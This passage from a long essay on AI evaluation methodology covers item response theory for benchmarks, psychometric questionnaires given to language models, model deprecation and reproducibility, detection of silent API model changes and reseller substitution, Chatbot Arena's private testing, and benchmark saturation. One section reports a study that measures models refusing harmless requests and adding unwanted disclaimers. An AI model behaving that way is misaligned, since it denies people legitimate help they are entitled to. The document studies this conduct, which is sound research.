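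In the simplest IRT model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, the gaps should never change. It gives every question the same discrimination, so the logarithm of the odds of success is just θ − b. For two models on one question, the difference is

(θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂

In the Rasch model, a question's difficulty cancels out when a tester compares two models, and the models' abilities cancel out when the tester compares two questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, gives this property, called specific objectivity, as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. If the Rasch model is right, adding a model to the test doesn't change the estimated gaps between the others, apart from random error. If the gaps change by more than that, the Rasch model doesn't describe the data. The objection therefore describes a fault that testers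 can check for, but doesn't show that every set of models must have it.

The shortage of test-takers is harder to fix. For a question of middling difficulty, the standard error of the estimated difficulty is at best about 2/√N, where N is the number of test-takers. That is 0.06 units with 1,000 pupils but 0.34 with 35 models, for a 95% margin of about ±0.7 units. Models that share an ancestor also tend to make the same mistakes, so 35 of them provide less information than 35 unrelated test-takers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) left out fine-tuned, merged and distilled models because clusters of near-copies can distort the fit.

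In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of fitting item response theory (IRT) models. They simulated answers under 18,000 conditions, with questions and abilities modelled on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in AI, so an IRT ranking needs a similar simulation check before anyone relies on it.

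### Describing failures without explaining them

Voudouris and colleagues also raise an objection that would hold even with a million unrelated models. In IRT fitted to performance alone, a high difficulty means that many systems failed the question, and a high ability means that a system passed questions that others failed. These estimates don't show why a system passed or failed. Two questions can have the same difficulty even though one requires a long calculation and the other an obscure fact. The estimates also don't show how to write a new question of a chosen difficulty.

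A single ability estimate can even rise while a model's performance falls. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Amber-6.7B does worse on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, as its training proceeds. But when the researchers fitted one ability scale across all their benchmarks, the model's estimated ability on that test rose, because the fit gave weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general upward trend. They fitted a separate scale for each benchmark instead.

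Voudouris and colleagues don't think this fault is inherent to IRT. In research on human working memory, psychologists can predict which recall tasks will be harder before anyone attempts them. For example, distracting items interfere more when they are the same as the items to remember but in a different order. IRT then refines an existing theory.

The linear logistic test model, a variant of IRT, computes a question's difficulty from its features. If each step of an arithmetic problem adds 0.5 units of difficulty and each carried digit adds 0.3 (invented figures), a problem with four steps and three carries has difficulty 2.9. A model with ability 2.9 should solve it half the time, and adding one more carry should lower that to 43%. A tester can write the new problem and check. These increments still have to be estimated from data on some set of models, so invariance matters here too, but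 now as the specific question of whether an extra carry adds the same difficulty for every family of models.

### Models and pupils find different questions hard

Some testers get around the shortage of models by using difficulty estimates from human exams. This works only if the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* They gave 18 openly available models 549 NAEP questions on reading, American history and economics, and 504 reading questions from Cambridge tests for learners of English. For each question, they recorded the probability that each model gave to each of the four answers, averaged over four orderings of the options. They then reduced the models' overconfidence to match the human answers as closely as possible, so the comparison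 shows the best case for the models.

If the same questions were hard for models and pupils, models would give the right answer a higher probability on questions that more pupils got right. The correlations between the two were strongest on the easiest level of the Cambridge test, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Most others were lower, and on some history questions for nine-year-olds they were negative, so those models gave the right answer a higher probability on the harder questions. Bigger models did not have higher correlations. The pupils' answers matched the difficulties from NAEP's IRT scale almost perfectly, so the questions were sound.

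Other work starts from the models and finds the same gap. *RIDE* (2025) fitted IRT to the answers of 35 models on mathematics problems and found a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human-assigned difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found mostly no correlation, or a negative one, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which simulated pupils gave difficulty estimates that were off by 1.90 units, on questions whose difficulty ranged only from −2 to 2. If the questions were spread evenly over that range, rating them all average would have been off by only about 1.15.

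These results undermine claims such as "the model performs at the level of an average 13-year-old". They are much less damaging to a scale made for models, because the same data can show that the questions that are hard for one model are also hard for others. A human scale fails for the reason Sühr and colleagues give, but only for comparing models with people.

### Asking models about themselves

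Sühr and colleagues' own example is a personality test, where models can differ from people more deeply because no answer is correct. They gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire 100 times. One statement, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in the answers (the square of the loading). For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. A score computed with the human loadings would therefore mean something different for GPT-4, and might mean nothing.

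This experiment is weaker than it looks because it compares differences between people with differences between runs of a single model. Nobody would expect one person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times to reproduce the pattern found across 470 people. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing 56 models with 20,993 people. Questionnaires usually contain reversed statements, so that a talkative person agrees with "I talk a lot" and disagrees with "I keep quiet". Across respondents, the average answers to the two kinds of statement have a covariance of

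σ²(bias) − σ²(trait)

where bias is a tendency to pick the same end of the scale whatever the statement. If the trait varies more between respondents, the covariance is negative, and if the bias varies more, it is positive. Response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance in people and 81% to 90% in models, according to the summary in *GYROval* (2026). Most of what looked like differences in personality between models was a difference in how readily they agreed with statements.

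Models' survey answers also separate related concepts less clearly than people's do. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer workplace and other surveys in place of people. One of these surveys measures engagement at work with subscales for vigour, dedication and absorption. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales were statistically indistinguishable in the models' answers, compared with 33% (4 of 12) in people's.

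A questionnaire could still be useful if its scores predicted behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with what the same models did in realistic tasks:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women.
- For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were moving house.
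- For morality, they advised on everyday dilemmas.

Rewording a statement or changing the punctuation made little difference to the answers, but reversing the order of the options made them much less consistent. The human standard for the reworded versions came from 150 Americans. The tests also correlated with one another as theory predicts, so models that scored higher on racism tended to score higher on sexism. Yet none of the scores matched behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, sometimes strongly, so a buyer who chose the model with the least sexist answers could have ended up with more sexist reference letters.

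### An instrument built for models

The mismatch might come from using human concepts. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, with 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times.

Contreras used half of the runs to find traits and the other half to confirm them. Five emerged: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They were consistent between the halves and did not match the five in the standard human personality model. But the sample covered so few developers that a single company could help to define a trait. Without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity trait from the remaining 21 matched the original only loosely (0.61, where 1 is identical).

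The models also answered 20 ordinary prompts five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The human and machine ratings agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this gap, because it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded.

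The choice of judge also matters. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the machine ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones, so a check against machine ratings alone would have suggested that the questionnaire worked.

Building a test for models is therefore not enough to make it valid, which is a warning for Sühr and colleagues' programme. But the failure was in self-description, which mathematics benchmarks do not rely on. The behaviour ratings in the same study look much more like measurements. People and machines agreed most about guardedness (0.63), the trait a safety tester would probably care about most.

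### Replies to both objections

Tests also fail invariance between groups of people, although critics sometimes treat this failure as special to AI. *GYROval* cites an analysis of a survey index of emancipative values, which concern personal freedom and equality. Only the part of the index on attitudes to choice is invariant across countries and cultural zones. The index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. Researchers who do insist on it can find and repair individual questions, and they have not abandoned cross-cultural surveys. The degree of bias still matters, because a questionnaire needs adjustment if bias causes 9% to 16% of the variance but needs replacing if bias causes more than 80%.

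Models are also easier to experiment on than people, which Sühr and colleagues list as an opportunity even though they argue against giving models human tests. A tester can change one answer option and observe the effect on the same model, and can run tests far longer than a person could complete.

The reply to the population objection is that a test scored against a fixed criterion doesn't need a reference population. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* defines difficulty by what a task demands, so the result doesn't depend on who else took the test. The drawback is that a success rate alone doesn't show whether solving 90% of such tasks is impressive.

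### What IRT has achieved so far

Stanford has mostly contributed methods. Truong and Koyejo's textbook surveys more than 70 benchmarks and converts their results into a common format, a table of models against questions, which researchers can analyse with free software. It also makes the statistical assumptions explicit. The Rasch model justifies adding up correct answers, while more flexible models give up that property to fit the data better. *Models* adds that testers can check the ordering conditions for an additive scale directly on AI systems. Researchers could use these tools to settle whether capability is a quantity, but they have not yet done so.

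Other groups have used IRT to link benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its Capabilities Index describes combining 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that took several of them, so it can compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard ones. The index keeps working after a single benchmark saturates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the scale to make forecasts and detect sudden accelerations in progress.

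The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted a one-parameter model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. Each additional 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times the odds, so it should solve 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

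A single score doesn't show how a model's performance varies across benchmarks. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, which should put it ahead of DeepSeek on every benchmark. It led by 16 points on a programming benchmark and 17 on abstract puzzles, but DeepSeek led on all three mathematics contests and one of the two science tests, mostly by only one or two points. The result also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. On the tests DeepSeek selected, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while on CAISI's list it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its list before it saw the results, which protects against picking favourable tests but doesn't make the list correct.

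Putting people on such a scale is riskier. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* treats nine tiers of human skill, from the average person to committees of experts, as extra test-takers beside the models. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the forecast dates for models overtaking people by a few months to years. The approach also assumes that a benchmark is equally hard for a person and a model of the same ability, which the school questions put in doubt.

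IRT is better supported when it is used only to predict how models will answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted it to the answers of 192 models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. A selected 1% to 3% of the questions was enough to predict performance on all of them. The fit also predicts which questions a model of a given ability should pass, so an unlikely pattern of answers can reveal that a company has changed a model while keeping its name.

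## Deployment records: models that change or disappear

A published score describes one model at one time. If the company that made it releases a better model, the score is still correct and anyone can check it, but most people now use something else. If the company alters the model and keeps its name, someone who repeats the test and gets a different number cannot tell whether the model changed or the first tester made a mistake. If the company withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test or run a new one. METR, for example, cannot re-test withdrawn models when it updates its tasks.

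### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 answered 98% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22% in June. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

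Formatting caused the drop in programming scores. The June version put extra marks around its code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly, and those marks stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. The same answers show a 42-point fall or an 18-point rise, depending on the scoring rule. With only 50 problems, chance might explain the rise, but not the fall.

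The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, not its capability. Companies rarely repeat the long main training that gives a model its abilities, but they often adjust its behaviour with cheaper further training. The study's first version had also tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always "composite", so both seemed to be guessing.

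The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on that test, so the March version did more than guess. This is compatible with the critics' finding, because they left out composites with small factors, while the revised test included even numbers, which are easy to rule out.

OpenAI offered both versions at the same time under separate dates, so the study did not uncover a secret change. It does show that the name "GPT-4" alone does not identify the version tested. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found eight studies that gave even less detail, identifying the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

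### Catching a change through the interface

Developers and researchers usually use a commercial model through an API, an interface that accepts text from their programs and returns an answer, so they cannot inspect the model. Running benchmarks several times a day would reveal large changes, but one project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

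*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes. Some interfaces return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next words. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one word or piece of a word, and record those probabilities. Because the probabilities fluctuate from request to request, the researchers average many readings from each of two periods and compare the averages. Then they shuffle the readings between the periods many times. If shuffling rarely produces a gap as large as the real one, they conclude that something has changed, either in the model or in the software and hardware that run it.

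In a test on 290 deliberately altered copies of five open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Its average AUC was 0.92. AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Asking 100 algebra questions from MMLU instead gave an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $332 a year.

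Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text. It sets the randomness of the model's word choice to its minimum and looks for prompts on which two words are still tied as the most likely. A tiny change to the model breaks such a tie, and one word then appears every time.

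If a tester sends each of five such prompts three times, an unchanged model will repeat one word all three times on a given prompt a quarter of the time, and will do so on all five prompts about once in 1,000 checks. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait until the pattern persists, as the researchers did in live monitoring. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at that cost.

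Both methods found changes in commercial services. Over more than four months, probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and any company can host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four hosting companies, but two did not reply and two would not give details, so nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 were changes to a model. The text-only method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of these was hosted by Together AI, whose public changelog confirms that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

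A reseller may also charge for one model and serve a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with those from the official interface on questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 controls with no substitution, although that is too few controls to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

Resellers are harder to catch when they swap the model on only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If a reseller sends 5% of requests to a model that scores 20 points lower, the benchmark score drops by 1 point, and an audit of 20 requests misses the substitute 36% of the time. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that an honest provider's hidden instructions or settings can also change its answers enough to trigger a false accusation. *API-TAIL*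 (2026) separates the two cases by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would hardly ever give, because honest settings tend to shift all the answers together.

### How long models stay available

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. The table measures each model's availability from the date in its name.

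| Model | Date in its name | Withdrawal date | Days available | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | 61 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 774 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 | 183 |
| GPT-4 (June version) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 | 184 |

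Counted in this way, the eight Claude models that Anthropic withdrew in 2026 had a median life of about 13 and a half months.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counts 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of the mentions, the model had already been withdrawn when the paper was published or was due to be withdrawn within two years. For models with a withdrawal date, the median gap between publication and withdrawal was 538 days. A third of the papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

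The position has worsened since Wolfrath and colleagues collected their data, when 898 mentions concerned withdrawn models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1 were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. These add about 3,900 mentions, bringing the total to over half of all mentions. GPT-4o, with 1,302 papers, follows on 14 January 2027. Wolfrath and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o to pick out the model names, so their own method will soon be hard to repeat exactly.

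### A validation study that outlasts its model

Suppose a hospital team starts validating GPT-5 for summarizing patient notes on 7 August 2025. The team spends two months getting approval, six months collecting and grading summaries, and two months on analysis and writing. Journal review takes another six months. This schedule is invented, but the model's dates are real.

| Day | The study | The model |
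|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team applies for approval | GPT-5 is new |
| 98 | Doctors are grading summaries | GPT-5.1 carries this date |
| 308 | The journal has just received the paper | OpenAI announces GPT-5's shutdown |
| 487 | The paper appears | Four days remain |

If the paper had used Claude Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5, it would have appeared four months after the model was withdrawn. Many studies are quicker. Wolfrath and colleagues counted 170 papers on GPT-5, which appeared on average about five months after the date in the model's name, although the count stops too early to include slow studies. Even that average is longer than the 98 days between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

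Model turnover hardly affects a benchmark that takes an afternoon, but it does affect studies that follow patients, pupils or workers for months. Those are the studies that can show whether a score predicts anything outside the test, so turnover mainly reduces the evidence about whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A team can shorten its study by preparing the cases, graders and analysis before the model exists, but if it needs a year of patient outcomes, it still has to wait a year.

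### Evidence that ages

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a way to reason about old evidence. They start from a decision, such as keeping a system in use, and from the confidence that the available evidence justifies in that decision. The organisation sets a threshold beforehand, higher for riskier decisions. Without new evidence, confidence falls, and when it drops below the threshold the organisation has to test again. As an illustration, they write

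confidence at time t = C₀ × e^(−λt)

where C₀ is the confidence at the start and λ is the rate of ageing. Suppose a hospital starts at 0.95 and requires 0.80. Its evidence expires after ln(0.95/0.80)/λ, or 0.172/λ. If λ is 0.02 a month, that is about eight and a half months, and if λ is 0.10, it is under two.

Srivastava and Sah call the curve illustrative, say that real ageing is often sudden, and have not tested their framework on real decisions. The formula is also flawed because it reduces confidence to zero, whereas their general account has confidence fall back to the level justified without any evidence.

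A smooth curve suits gradual changes, such as shifts in a hospital's patients or in how much its doctors rely on the summaries, but a model's withdrawal is abrupt. Results about Claude Opus 4.1 were as relevant to users on 4 August 2026 as on the day before, but on 5 August the model was no longer available through Anthropic's own service. Srivastava and Sah recommend timing new tests by measured ageing instead of the calendar, and change detection makes this practical for silent updates. A hospital that pays a few dollars a year for hourly checks can re-test when the model changes.

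### Four remedies

A dated version keeps a model fixed, so a tester who gets a different score next month can attribute the difference to the test or chance. This keeps the level of scores comparable for as long as the provider keeps the version. No changes were flagged on OpenAI's endpoints, which suggests that providers can keep a version fixed as promised. But they can still remove settings that tests rely on. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change the randomness setting, so testers can't use them to repeat a test that fixed it near zero. The text-only detection method also needs that setting, so it won't work on these models as published.

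Preserving a withdrawn model's weights keeps performance levels comparable for longer, because someone could give the old model a test written a decade later. Anthropic has committed to long-term preservation and hopes to make past models available again at some point. It acknowledges that researchers meanwhile lose access for comparative studies, so outsiders cannot yet use the preserved weights to make such comparisons.

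Testers can compare new models with withdrawn ones themselves by running an open-weight reference model alongside each new model. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on the 2025 test and 50% on a harder 2026 test. A model that its maker has since withdrawn scored 65% on the 2025 test, and a new model scores 70% on the 2026 test. The withdrawn model's odds of success were 1.24 times the reference's (65/35 divided by 60/40), and the new model's odds are 2.33 times the reference's. So the new model has about 1.9 times the odds of the withdrawn one, although no one ran both on the same test.

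This calculation links the two levels by assuming, as the Rasch model does, that the 2026 questions are harder by the same amount for every model. Using several references from different families would make it easier to spot when that assumption fails. A frozen reference cannot learn questions that leak after its release. But tests will eventually become too hard for it, and testers will have to run it alongside a newer one on the same tests, much as statisticians chain price indices across generations of computers.

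Open weights help only if somebody keeps running them. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used one commercial service to test how consistently eight open models extract the structure of a prompt. Within ten weeks the service had withdrawn four of them. Anyone who still has the weights could run those models elsewhere, but the largest of the eight has 675 billion parameters, too many for most laboratories' equipment.

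The easiest remedy is to store every answer. Sarkar kept 293 raw outputs and used them, without any new measurement, to show that switching between two equally defensible ways of merging repeated runs changed four of the eight rows in the ranking. *ChatLog* (2023) was an early example of this practice, recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals. Stored answers let later researchers correct a faulty grader and recheck an old ranking. They also help protect the construct, because readers can see which answers earned high scores. The dispute over GPT-4's prime numbers depended on answers that Chen and colleagues had released. But stored answers cannot show how a model would respond to a new question. Sarkar could not find out why another model had never returned a result, because that model was gone too by then.

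### Astronomers and epidemiologists

Other sciences manage to study objects that change or disappear. A supernova fades within months or years and never repeats. Astronomers measure its brightness against reference stars and keep the images. When a star exploded in 1987, they used older surveys to identify which one it was. Influenza viruses mutate every year, so epidemiologists freeze samples and estimate the vaccine's effectiveness again each season rather than relying on the previous season's estimate.

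AI testers can do all of this too, and their task is easier in one respect because a company can keep an exact copy of a model, which no astronomer can do with a star. Old models are lost because of commercial decisions about computing capacity, not because they can't be preserved. However, a company can refuse testers access to its models, a problem astronomers don't have with supernovae.

AI testers lack the kind of theory that lets astronomers apply results from one object to the next. The next supernova will obey the same physics as the last, so measurements of dead stars accumulate, but no established law connects GPT-5's results with GPT-6's. Influenza is a closer comparison, because a new strain can overturn what researchers learned from the old one. Epidemiologists have still built a lasting science by repeating estimates with the same methods. The methods and the long series of estimates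 make up most of what lasts, while each season's number goes out of date.

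## Reviews and audits of published benchmarks, and the remedies proposed

Epidemiologists can repeat an estimate every season because they largely agree on how to make it. Several groups have reviewed the published work on AI benchmarks to see whether its methods are worth repeating, and they found faults almost everywhere. Those faults could come from carelessness, which testers can correct, or from something about AI that would cause faults even in careful testing.

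### What the reviewers counted

In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 papers that examined testing in areas of machine learning as varied as translation, image recognition and recommender systems, and found the same faults recurring. A common score for machine translation depends on settings that papers often leave out. Changing those settings can move the score by 1.8 points, while only 0.14 points separated the top two systems on one translation leaderboard. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, one in ten test images had a duplicate in the training data.

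Studies of ImageNet, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 Kaggle contests found little or none of the overfitting expected after researchers had reused popular test sets for up to a decade. Most of that evidence concerns classification, and all of it predates ChatGPT.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed criticism of benchmarks up to the end of 2024 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They collected about 100 papers by following citations backwards and forwards from well-cited critiques, and sorted the complaints into nine groups, ranging from poor documentation to commercial pressure. In one case, a model seemed to recognize collapsed lungs on X-rays but was detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. In another, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to a programming contest site before 5 September 2021,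 but none of those added later.

Both reviews show which faults occur, but neither can show how common they are, because the reviewers searched for criticism. The reviews are also not fully independent, because Raji co-wrote Liao and colleagues' review and Raji's objection to benchmarks of general ability is a central reference for Eriksson and colleagues.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, could estimate frequencies because they started from benchmarks. They took 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445. These are some of their results:

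| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Drew at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The last decimal place in these figures means little, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, including some of the most influential.

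Even so, the 16% is too low for coding errors to explain. Suppose two models score 80% and 83% on 500 questions. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. The other 84% of papers left out this kind of calculation, which takes about a minute for anyone who has the stored answers.

### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

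Chatbot Arena, a website whose organisers now call it Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then gives each model a strength π such that

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena's rating method uses the Rasch model, with the opposing AI's strength in place of the question's difficulty. On Arena's published scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

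In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models on Chatbot Arena. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions at once and published a score only for the version they released. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

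To show how much luck can affect a model's ranking, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that keeps the higher score still benefits from the noise. A margin of about 21 points means a standard error of about 10.5, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about two standard errors, or 21 points, too high. Arena's own simulation, with 3,000 votes, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests. Both figures are far below the simulated gains that Singh and colleagues reported. Those gains are also inconsistent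 with each other, at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates this luck from real differences between versions. Fresh votes after release gradually remove the effect of luck, and if one version really is better, finding it is part of what a benchmark is for. This answers the charge of inflated scores but leaves the ranking of companies open to doubt, because a company that tries 27 versions can beat a slightly better company that tries one. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first replies skipped this point.

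On Arena, a "better" model is also one that the site's visitors like more. Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a model the same amount of extra training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it drawn from Arena conversations. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively, against a fixed rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, so the Arena data improved performance on Arena's kind of question but not on MMLU. Arena objected that a language model judged ArenaHard, whereas people vote on the site. The experiment therefore shows that companies could train for the leaderboard's style of question, but not how many places they would gain.

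Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's rules a year later, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, took up some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private trials | No. Arena tells only the company |
| Limit the number of private versions per company | No fixed limit. Companies may test several, subject to capacity |
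| Retire the same share of company-owned and open models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | In part. New and leading models may appear more often |
| List every retired model | Yes |

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which corrects for luck in the earlier score. Companies that list a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the listed one. Arena did not adopt three of the five recommendations, including public scores for private trials and a fixed limit on private versions, which would restrain large companies most. Arena could publish every private score now, so the obstacle is what it and its biggest contributors want, not a difficulty in measurement.

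### How many benchmarks have stopped separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it no longer distinguishes them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks of text models, chosen from developers' reports, widely cited papers and targeted searches, and found high or very high saturation in 29.

That proportion depends on their formula. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, and define the saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and they count 0.7 or more as high. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions.

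Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth best scores 91%. The formula treats the test as if it had 20 questions, so the standard error is 8 points, R is 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which is high. With all 400 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points, R is 2.2 and the index is 0.007, which is in the lowest category. Most statisticians would say that the test separates the two models.

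Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices matter by counting every question. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, but the order from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). Counting every question can only lower the index, so the share of saturated benchmarks would be smaller than 29 in 60, perhaps much smaller. Their ranking is therefore more dependable than the 29-in-60 figure.

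Their other well-known result, that keeping a test private does not protect it from saturation, is based on four private benchmarks. Even if privacy cut the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. The finding that larger tests are less saturated follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

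Saturation is also not always a fault. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test measures what it should, many models scoring near the top means that they can do the task. A saturated test can also still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has a judge compare pairs of correct answers to questions that the top models already solve, and estimates ability from those comparisons. This predicted ability better than the baseline did, but the advantage was smaller on the subset of questions that more of the models had solved.

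### FrontierMath, from 5% to 97.6%

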